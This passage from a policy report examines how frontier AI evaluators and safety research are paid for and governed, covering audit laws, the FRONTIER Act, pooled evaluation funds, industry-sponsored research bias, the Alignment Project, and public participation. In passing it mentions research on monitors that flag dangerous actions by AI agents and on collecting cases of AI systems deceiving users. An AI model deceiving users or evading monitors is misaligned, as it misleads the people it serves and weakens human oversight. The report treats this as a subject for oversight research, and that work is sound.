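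Each developer also matters far more than each plant did. The regulator would have lost little if one of 473 plants had refused to cooperate, but if one of five developers resists, the fund might lose a fifth of its income and perhaps access to the most important model. So the results from Gujarat are good evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report, but they provide little evidence about whether a regulator could resist pressure from a handful of very rich companies.

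### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement so far. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the companies, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't name a body to approve them. If "financially independent" rules out owning shares in a developer but allows renewable contracts, an auditor could still depend on one developer for most of its income.

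Under SB 813, passed in September 2026, California can designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must demonstrate their expertise, independence and methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor. A strict evaluator therefore risks losing a client to a more lenient rival, or having the client give up on evaluations altogether.

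Connecticut has a pilot scheme in which the state approves up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

These laws also differ in scope. The Illinois law covers catastrophes, while Connecticut can set its own standards of risk and harm for AI systems in use. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks and uses need an outside evaluation, so that developers and evaluators don't make that decision themselves.

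### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and IVOs

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside review. One is a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its own safety framework. Section 4(c) of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment, or the amount paid, depend on the audit's results.

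This rule would not change the $800,000 loss. The developer in that example paid the same $2 million whatever the evaluator found, and the findings affected only the evaluator's chance of another contract. To address the loss, Congress would have to restrict who can end or renew the contract.

The largest developers would face a tougher review. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would still pick the IVO, and the bill has no separate rule on how to pay it.

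However, the developer would have less control over the work. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the assessment, and the IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could remove trade secrets and certain other information from the public version, but the government could see the full report and decide whether the developer had removed too much. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. These rules would make it difficult to hide a finding once the IVO had written it down, but they would do less to stop an IVO from choosing a milder test.

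The licence gives an IVO a reason to be careful. The government must revoke the licence if models that the IVO approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Suppose an IVO has five clients and earns $10 million a year. Hiding a problem saves it $800,000 in expected fees next year, while losing its licence would cost it $10 million. Hiding the problem therefore loses it money only if the chance of losing its licence is above 8 per cent. The actual chance may be lower, because many weak safeguards never lead to a disaster.

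The government could raise the chance by ordering extra assessments that "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These are the closest thing in the bill to the re-checks in Gujarat. They would work best if a different IVO did the second assessment and the first one couldn't predict when it would happen. The bill allows these checks but doesn't require any.

The bill also protects licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Without this protection, a small evaluator might refuse the work because one claim could bankrupt it. But victims would then have little chance of winning damages from a careless evaluator, whose main risk would be losing its licence. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on how independent IVOs are. It could find that they lack independence, but only after the contracts were in place.

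### What developers have promised

Some companies have now promised to adopt some of the same ideas. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, so a company that dislikes its auditor's work can replace the auditor or ignore the accord without breaking a law. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent evaluation.

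Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's before a model's release. That would be far more than evaluators have usually had. An evaluator inside the company can ask questions as they arise and notice things that nobody would have put in a report.

But an evaluator working inside a company depends on that company for its position. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner for this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so its commercial interests extend well beyond one evaluation contract. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule that would stop an IVO from selling advice, or help with fixing problems, to a developer it evaluates.

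The terms of access and publication are also unsettled. Anthropic has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", but this doesn't specify whether evaluators could see a document the company would rather keep private. According to Kalkar and colleagues, disagreements over publishing findings have already begun to threaten evaluators' independence.

An evaluator chosen by the developer can still publish a critical report. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its reviews of part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it published both its original review and an updated one so that readers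 could see its initial assessment.

This is an example of an adverse finding reaching the public. It also shows that a developer can have reasons to invite a critic, such as wanting to know about a mistake. But we can't infer from a single published review how often evaluators soften their criticism, or how often developers avoid the evaluators most likely to criticize them.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

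Anthropic has proposed stronger rules than the ones it now works under. In a June 2026 policy framework, it warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them (Anthropic, 2026). It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and that highly rated ones could be randomly assigned to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, and thought a government evaluator might eventually replace the private ones.

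The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was much weaker on this point. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act has the same limited protection. Anthropic's draft would also require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

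Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed. They would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The history of credit ratings makes that a reasonable fear. The draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override Illinois's audit law, but the draft would put less in its place.

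An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The framework presented its ideas on funding and random assignment only as options, so the company didn't break a firm commitment by leaving them out. But these were the parts that would have weakened its control over who evaluates it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill was still an early private draft in early November.

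### How a pooled fund would handle one evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan for taking this control away from developers. To see how it would work, suppose that Birch, the invented developer that spends heavily on training, has a new model that needs an evaluation.

Birch has already paid the fee that the law requires in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation its models are likely to need. The money goes to a fund administrator inside the body that licenses evaluators. The administrator is governed separately from the rest of that body, and neither developers nor evaluators help to run it. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.

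The administrator divides the fund into five accounts. The main one pays for evaluations, and a protected reserve pays for repeat tests and responses to incidents. The other three cover public reporting, administration, and grants for better methods and new evaluators. Birch can't stop the administrator from using the reserve to recheck a result.

Licensed evaluators then bid for the work. Each submits a plan that names the exact model version, the question it will try to answer, its methods and the evidence it needs. The licensing body decides whether the requests for evidence are proportionate. A committee rules out bidders without the right expertise or security and compares the prices of the rest. If several are suitable, it can rotate the work among them. Birch may object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't choose the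 evaluator.

During the evaluation, Birch refuses to hand over some training records. Birch then has to propose an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so Birch can't pass by withholding evidence.

The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes each stage, such as collecting the data or submitting the final report. The administrator doesn't see the findings, so it can't reward favorable ones. The evaluator sends the full report to Birch and the licensing body. If Birch needs to fix something, the relevant regulator or court gets the full report too. Birch can respond, make changes and ask for a new test. If Birch disputes the science, a separate panel of evaluators, paid from the reserve, reviews the finding.

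The public gets less information. It sees a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and the limitations, along with combined findings from many evaluations. Anthropic's June framework would let evaluators publish more, including almost anything that isn't confidential. A legislature could use the fund to choose evaluators and the framework's rule to decide what they may publish.

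### Should a legislature set up the fund now?

The fund would choose evaluators mainly by merit, which makes sense when few people can do the work but gives up some of the protection of a lottery. Suppose Birch's objections to an adverse report reduce the evaluator's chance of another $2 million assignment by five percentage points. The evaluator would still lose an expected $100,000, an eighth of the loss under the present system. The committee could draw lots among equally qualified evaluators.

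Kalkar and colleagues base their fee system partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and gets its money from compulsory charges. The board is a useful precedent for collecting the money, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the Gujarat experiment is a better guide to assigning evaluators.

The plan also needs several bodies that don't yet exist, including the licensing body, the fund administrator and the organisations that would certify evaluators. That is a lot of new bodies for a handful of frontier developers, although Kalkar and colleagues also want the plan to cover businesses that use AI. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, and those organisations might gain from such a fund, so there is reason to ask for evidence that each new body is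 necessary.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may approve developers without real scrutiny, and says that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But it recommends no payment model and calls for research first, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform and the best one for frontier AI remains unclear.

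That caution is fair, but waiting could make a fund harder to set up. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and by then some evaluators may have built their businesses around contracts with developers. They would have good reason to oppose a fund that might assign their clients to other evaluators.

A simpler reform would be to give each evaluator a single three-year contract that the developer could not end early or renew. The evaluator would then lose no income from that developer by reporting an adverse finding, but the finding might still deter other developers from hiring it. If three other developers each became 10 percentage points less likely to offer it a contract worth $2 million a year, it would lose $600,000 in expected fees in the first year of those contracts. Fixed contracts are therefore a weaker remedy than assignment in an industry where all the buyers know each other.

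A government could also test the alternatives by paying a second evaluator, chosen at random, to examine an identical copy of each model that a developer's chosen auditor evaluates. Six developers with two models a year each would provide 24 pairs of reports in two years. This sample is much smaller than Gujarat's 473 plants and would miss a subtle bias. But if the gap were as wide as in Gujarat, the developers' auditors would report serious problems in about two of the 24 models, and the randomly chosen evaluators would report them in about 14.

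## Who should steer research that AI developers help to fund?

A pooled fund would take away developers' say in who evaluates them, with little loss to the work. Research on how to keep AI systems under control is a harder case, because the people who build the systems may know better than anyone which research is worth doing, but they also sell those systems. A developer that pays a fifth of a programme's costs can influence how everyone else's money is spent by suggesting topics, scoring applications, or supplying a model that only some projects need.

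### What developers know

Many university researchers work on small models or on ones that anyone can download. Suppose one such researcher designs a monitor that checks everything an AI agent does and flags dangerous actions. An engineer at a frontier developer could tell her in ten minutes that the company's agents now work for days at a time, that her monitor would double the cost of every task, and that a colleague tried something similar last year and gave up. She couldn't have learned these things from a research council, and knowing them could save her two years and the taxpayer £500,000.

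Kalkar and colleagues cite an economic argument that people who engage in a risky activity know more about its risks than outsiders do. Under the same argument, these people may still spend too little on understanding or reducing those risks. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to ask them what the obstacles are, but a weaker reason to let them decide which obstacles public money should remove.

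Developers and their suppliers also have far more computing power than universities. When AISI's Alignment Project began in July 2025, Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A typical grant wouldn't pay for many experiments on that scale.

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, explained the company's contribution to the project by arguing that no organisation working alone will solve the hardest problems, and that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. This is a good reason for a developer to fund outside research, and also to leave the choice of teams to others, since the developer may well prefer teams that share its assumptions.

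Suppose two teams each ask for £500,000. One wants to make models follow long instructions more reliably. The other wants to find out whether the usual way of training models can ever produce one that is safe to leave unattended. The first project would improve a product that OpenAI sells, while a bad result from the second could cast doubt on it. An OpenAI scientist could honestly score the first project higher because its goals are clearer and it is more likely to finish on time.

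### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has the most evidence on what happens when companies pay for research on their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed that evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they found 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials.

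Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the drug or device worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the bias that Lundh and colleagues found, so a trial can apparently pass those checks and still be biased towards its sponsor.

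A study can favor its funder by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. An AI researcher could likewise compare a developer's safeguard with no safeguard, and never with a competitor's.

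The Cochrane figures have limits. Lundh and colleagues stopped searching for papers in 2015. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that nineteen of the papers they reviewed looked at how large the drugs' effects were, but reported them too differently to combine. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show a clear difference either way. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even if every trial were fair.

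The pattern does not appear everywhere, either. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula and found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. But only 11 of those trials clearly had no industry funding, so the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable bias. Seven of the 11 reached a positive conclusion, compared with 32 of the 40 that industry sponsored.

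For governments that share costs with developers, the more relevant clinical trials are those with mixed funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials that industry alone paid for (279 of 303) and in 80 per cent of those where industry shared the cost with others (85 of 106). The other funders may have restrained the companies, or public funders may join trials whose outcome is harder to predict, in which case sharing the cost made no difference.

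Most research on AI alignment doesn't test a product that someone is about to sell, so we can't assume these ratios apply to it. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that much less is known about industry's effect on basic science. Sponsors' effect on the choice of topic is a closer comparison for a grant programme. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also describes a study of research projects that the food industry sponsored. Of these, 40 per cent focused on lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10 per cent on highly processed food. Each project may have been accurate, but together they directed attention away from what the sponsors sell.

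The evidence that industry money skews what academics study is weaker than the evidence on drug trials. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, scholars disagree about whether it happens. Many of their studies relied on asking scientists, who may not notice the influence. An AI developer's influence on the choice of topics is therefore a plausible risk, but nobody can yet reliably quantify it.

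### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million and had more than £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the increase. The announcement gave no figure for any other funder, so readers couldn't work out how much of the total came from AI companies.

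The public funders include AISI, Australia's and Canada's AI safety institutes, and UK Research and Innovation. The corporate funders are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and several other charities and investment funds have also contributed.

The project's about 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to Granted AI, a website about research grants. The 60 awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover roughly 12 awards of average size.

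OpenAI has the right to score applications alongside the independent panel, but whether this lets it steer research depends on which projects it prefers. Suppose the panel would have funded 48 projects without OpenAI's money, and OpenAI backs 12 of those. AISI can then spend what it saves on the next 12 projects in the panel's ranking, so OpenAI's preferences don't change which projects get funded. If OpenAI instead backs 12 projects from near the bottom of the shortlist, its £5.6 million funds projects the panel rated lower, though the other funders' money still goes where the panel wanted.

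The influence could be wider if applicants knew about the scoring and wrote their proposals to please OpenAI. A researcher who doubts that today's training methods can ever be safe might leave that question out of her application, or might not apply. Even an honest record of the panel's decisions wouldn't reveal this loss, because it would cover only what applicants submitted.

The project also has a seven-member advisory board, which includes the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, as well as Sydney Levine, Zico Kolter and Buck Shlegeris. Levine works for Google DeepMind. The government lists Kolter by his post at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which is best known for work on one of the project's two priority questions, how to stop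 AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt.

These people are on the board because they know the subject, and nothing suggests that any of them has favoured an employer or a pet theory. But the UK government says that the board leads the project without saying whether its members vote on grants. Neither of the government's two announcements gives a rule for when a member must step aside. AISI could settle much of this by publishing each member's interests and the decisions they took no part in.

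When the government announced the first grants, it expected to open a second round in summer 2026. By August, AISI had closed applications and thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher hoping for a second grant therefore can't be sure which funder she will have to satisfy.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a much larger joint venture with developers, a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect outbreaks early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, so the two companies appear to be paying for up to two thirds of it.

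The developers' contribution is mostly credit for using their own products. HM Treasury describes the £200 million as "AI model credits". The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and that Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. It says Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

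Credits cost a developer less to provide than their full price. If running the models costs 40 per cent of what customers pay, £200 million of credits would cost the two companies £80 million, which is less than the government is giving. The lab may still value the credits at full price if it would otherwise have bought them. It may value the access even more, because developers restrict how ordinary customers can use the models for biology, and a laboratory working on vaccines needs answers those customers can't get.

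Credits can also steer research without anyone asking for a favour. Suppose the lab's director has two proposals that would each cost £2 million. One would test sewage for new viruses at 50 sites and analyse the results with ordinary statistics. The other would have AI models read every new paper on viruses. She would have to pay for the sewage project in cash, but she could pay for the AI project with credits that she can't spend on anything else. She might sensibly choose the AI project even if she thought it only half as useful. If it went well, it would also give other governments a new reason to buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

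The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. Its scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and charities, and the government has promised more details about the committee later. The announcement leaves open who will appoint the directors, whether OpenAI and Anthropic will have seats on the committee, and who will own any vaccine or detection method the lab discovers. These terms matter more than the committee's scientific standing, because a committee that only advises can't overrule a director who needs next year's credits.

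Some of the people involved have worked for both the government and Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Such moves are common in a small field and don't show that Anthropic got special terms. But Clifford's experience means the company knows very well how ministers think about such deals, so the public has good reason to want the terms in writing.

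Developers could give up more control by handing over cash in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, but the company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. A developer couldn't give up as much control by donating credits, because the lab could use them only if the developer kept running the models.

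### Car makers, bookmakers and farmers

For decades, other industries have paid for research on their own risks or products, under rules that give them very different amounts of influence. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution in the United States. Britain's gambling levy pays for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, and Australia's rural research corporations serve farming, fishing and forestry.

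| | Health Effects Institute | British gambling levy | Australian rural corporations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Gambling companies, by law | Producers, mostly through compulsory levies, with matching money from government |
| Who sets the agenda? | The institute, after consulting its sponsors | Ministers divide the money; UK Research and Innovation plans the research | Each corporation, after consulting producers and government |
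| Who picks the projects? | An independent research committee | UK Research and Innovation, with expert reviewers | The corporation |

The Health Effects Institute was founded in 1980, when vehicle makers and the agency that regulated their emissions had little trust in each other's science. Both still fund it, according to Kalkar and colleagues. One committee chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work, so no reviewer has to admit to having backed a bad project.

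In the 1990s, industry groups disputed findings by Harvard researchers that linked fine particles in the air of six American cities to earlier deaths. The institute commissioned outside experts to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original results. Vehicle makers had therefore helped pay for evidence that supported tighter limits on pollution.

Much of the institute's credibility comes from having sponsors with opposing interests. The Alignment Project has less of that protection because its sponsors' interests overlap. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed OpenAI's money by calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". His department wants British businesses to use more AI, and OpenAI wants to sell it to them. Both sponsors have good reason to welcome research that makes AI more trustworthy, but neither has an obvious interest in research showing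 that customers trust it too much.

Britain's gambling levy gives companies the least influence. Until 2025, gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but could choose how much to give, and some gave token amounts. Most of the money went to one charity, GambleAware, and researchers who took the money were suspected of going easy on the industry. A compulsory levy replaced this system in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and online firms generally pay the top rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year and reserved 20 per cent for research, through UK Research and Innovation. GambleAware decided to close by the end of March 2026.

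Under the gambling levy, a company can't withdraw its money if it dislikes a study. But the levy doesn't make companies share their data, and researchers who study how people become addicted to online slot machines need records of what those people played. A legislature that copied the levy for AI would need a separate rule on researchers' access to models.

Australia gives levy payers a strong say. Wool growers, for example, vote every three years on the size of their levy, and those who pay more get more votes. In 2024 they kept it at 1.5 per cent of the sale price. The government generally matches what a corporation spends on research, up to 0.5 per cent of the value of the industry's output, so an industry that produces A$2 billion of food a year could get up to A$10 million. New levy laws that took effect in January 2025 kept this basic arrangement.

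This works fairly well because the growers who pay for research on wheat disease lose their crop if the research is bad. Even so, in 2011 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended halving the limit on matching money from the government. The commission thought growers would have paid for much of the research themselves, and it wanted a new body to fund rural research with wider public benefits. The government kept the old limit.

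AI developers differ from wheat growers in two ways. If developers choose the wrong safety research, most of the resulting harm could fall on people who had no vote. There are also far fewer developers than growers, so one company could dominate a vote. In the hypothetical industry of Alder, Birch and Cedar, where charges depend on revenue, Alder would have 70 per cent of the votes if votes were proportional to payments, and could set the agenda alone.

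A legislature could combine the better parts of these systems by collecting the money through law, as Britain does from bookmakers, and using separate committees to choose and review projects, as the Health Effects Institute does. Developers would advise on the agenda but would not choose the projects. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule for evaluation contracts, under which companies may give technical advice on the requirements but may not vote on who wins the contracts.

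### Matching what several developers support

A developer may recommend research that it wouldn't spend its own money on. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a way to find out which research developers value enough to fund. Each developer would contribute to the projects it liked, and the government would top up the projects that attracted the most contributors. This mechanism is called quadratic matching or quadratic funding, and the economist Glen Weyl and two co-authors developed its formula for public goods in general.

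If $n$ developers contribute the sums $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ to a project, the project receives a total of

$$F = \left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\right)^2.$$

The government pays the difference between $F$ and what the developers gave. Suppose developers put £1 million into a project between them.

| Contributors | Each gives | Government adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
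| 1 | £1 million | Nothing | £1 million |
| 2 | £500,000 | £1 million | £2 million |
| 4 | £250,000 | £3 million | £4 million |

A project that only one company wants gets no public money, which is sensible if the work mainly helps that company's product. The formula also deals with free-riding. Suppose four developers would benefit equally from a project. Normally, each gets only a quarter of the benefit from every pound it gives. With the formula, when all four contribute equally, an extra pound from any of them raises the project's total by about £4. A quarter of the benefit from £4 equals the full benefit from £1, so each developer has the right incentive to give.

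This calculation counts only the benefits to contributors, so it leaves out a pensioner who would be safer if the project succeeded but hasn't paid into it. Trout tries to solve this by making matching part of a larger insurance scheme. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each large training run, and the fee would rise with experts' estimates of the risk of disaster. Developers would then want research that reduces those risks, because it would lower their fees. A government that adopted the matching without the fees would add public money to whatever research several developers found commercially useful.

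The formula also works badly when contributors cooperate in secret. Suppose two developers each have a favourite project that does nothing for the other. If each gives £500,000 to its own project, the government adds nothing. But if they agree to give £250,000 each to both projects, each project receives £1 million. The developers have spent no more than before, and taxpayers have added £500,000 to each project. A single developer with £1 million could do even better by giving £250,000 in its own name and £250,000 through each of three other firms. Its project would then receive £4 million instead of £1 million.

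In a scheme with thousands of small donors, an official might notice that a group of them always gave to the same projects. With six frontier developers, she couldn't learn much from that pattern, because the formula is meant to reward projects that several developers back. Some developers also have financial ties to each other. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. All four companies support the Alignment Project, and an official running a matching scheme would have to decide whether to count them as four contributors or two.

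Each contributor also has a lot of power when there are few of them. If five developers each give £100,000 to a project, it receives £2.5 million. If a sixth gives the same amount, it receives £3.6 million. By choosing whether to give £100,000, the sixth developer therefore decides whether the project gets another £1 million of public money, and could ask the researchers for something in return.

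Trout recognises the dangers of collusion and of one contributor posing as several, and wants more tests of the method. A government that tried it could cap the matching money for each project and have a research council draw up the list of eligible projects first. The council would then make the main decision about the agenda, and developers' contributions would only help to rank the projects on its list.

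### Foundations as a counterweight

Charitable foundations generally don't sell AI, so they can pay for work that developers would prefer nobody did. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of monitoring AI systems after release, for instance by collecting conversations in which users caught a system deceiving them. Bollinger and colleagues think steady funding from outside the industry would do more for this work than any other structural change, and that philanthropic money could start it now. A developer has little reason to pay outsiders to look for failures in its product, and a minister may want results before the next election.

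Some philanthropic funders, however, have ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google. OpenAI's foundation announced in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, but much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, is funding a laboratory study together with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*. A charity in that position is a useful check on the industry only if it can publish results that its partner dislikes.

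Another objection is that foundations have their own ideas about which risks matter. Several of the largest donors in AI safety worry most about catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or humanity losing control of AI. Suppose a doctoral student wants to study how criminals use AI to defraud old people. If most grants are for work on catastrophes, she may well change her topic. After ten years of such decisions, the field would have plenty of experts on losing control of AI and few on fraud. If a government asked those experts what to fund, they would say that catastrophes were the priority.

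Kalkar and colleagues warn against leaving evaluation to one industry and one "ideological camp". They point out that disclosure can help to manage a financial conflict of interest, while an ideological one is harder to identify. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* takes the opposite view of medical research, arguing that everyone has beliefs and professional interests, but company money acts as a "megaphone" that amplifies one set of interests across a whole field.

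That is a convincing defence of a scientist with strong opinions. It is less convincing for a foundation that gives away $100 million a year, because the foundation, like a developer, can amplify its views. Still, a developer loses sales if research shows that its product is dangerous, whereas a foundation that worries about pandemics loses no money if the risk turns out to be small, though it may be too proud to admit the mistake.

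Foundations counterbalance developers better if they run their own programmes than if they pay into the same fund. A researcher whom the Alignment Project turned down could then take her proposal to a funder with different priorities. But several private funders can all ignore the same subject. The student who wants to study fraud has nothing to offer a developer's product team, and her subject isn't among the catastrophes that a foundation focuses on, so she depends on a public funder that sets its priorities without waiting to see what its partners will pay for.

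## How can taxpayers and people at risk have a say?

A public funder won't pay for research on AI-assisted fraud unless somebody persuades it that fraud matters. The victims seldom organise to do that, because each has too little at stake. A government that wants to hear from them has to decide whom to ask, and about which of the five decisions, and then ask them.

### Paying, being affected and being a citizen

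A person can claim a say in public spending because she helped to pay for it, because its results affect her, or because she is a citizen of the state that spends the money. All three reasons apply to most British adults, so the distinction rarely matters. It matters more for AI, because the companies sell across borders. It would matter, for example, if Britain paid for AISI through taxes and a levy on developers.

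| | Has paid? | Is affected? | Can vote for Parliament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pensioner in Leeds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A French nurse working in London | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shopkeeper in Nairobi who uses an AI assistant | No | Yes | No |
| A 14-year-old in Leeds | Hardly | Yes | No |
| An American developer | Yes, through the levy | Yes, through its sales | No |

People who have paid have a good reason to ask where the money went, but payment is a weak reason to let them direct it. A levy is compulsory, like a speeding fine, and paying a fine doesn't give a driver a vote on the police budget. If influence depended on payment, the developer would have more of it than everyone else in the table combined.

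*Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* sets out the usual argument in medicine, which is that people with a disease bear its burden and therefore have a right to help decide the direction of research. Findings are also more likely to change practice if they address problems that patients really have. Both reasons apply to a woman whose photograph somebody has turned into a sexual image with AI. They are harder to apply to humanity losing control of AI, which would harm everyone, but only if it happened. An official who lists the affected groups is therefore already judging which risks are likely.

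Giving every adult citizen one vote avoids that problem, because nobody has to prove a payment or an injury. But the nurse, the shopkeeper and the teenager then have to rely on other people's votes. A government can partly make up for this by asking them about priorities, since setting priorities requires knowing what harms people face. It can leave decisions about taxes and total funding to representatives whom voters can remove.

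### What each channel can reach

| Channel | Decisions it can reach | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | All five, but mainly how to raise the money and how much to spend | Yes, if it passes a law |
| Lay members of boards and panels | Who receives the money, and sometimes what to spend it on | Partly, because they hold some of the votes |
| Public priority-setting | What to spend it on | No |
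| Citizens' assembly | Any that the organisers put to it | Only if the government has agreed to be bound |
| Consultation | Any that the government asks about | No |

A legislature has the most power, but voters can direct it only very roughly. AISI's yearly budget is less than 0.01 per cent of British government spending, and hardly anyone will choose a member of Parliament on that basis. A specialist committee gives the subject more attention but can only make recommendations. Ireland's parliament has a committee on AI, whose first interim report made 85 recommendations, including making the committee permanent and holding a citizens' assembly on AI, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee had to recommend the assembly again in its second report, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on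 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

Consultation is the cheapest way to give people a say, and probably the weakest. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited the public to comment on the risks of AI. All three could have done more to tell citizens about the invitation and give them the information they needed to respond. Policymakers then did little to answer the concerns people raised. A government could fix this fairly easily by publishing what people asked for and its reasons for agreeing or refusing. Informing the public is harder, because the people with the least time and knowledge are the least likely to reply.

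### Citizens' assemblies on AI

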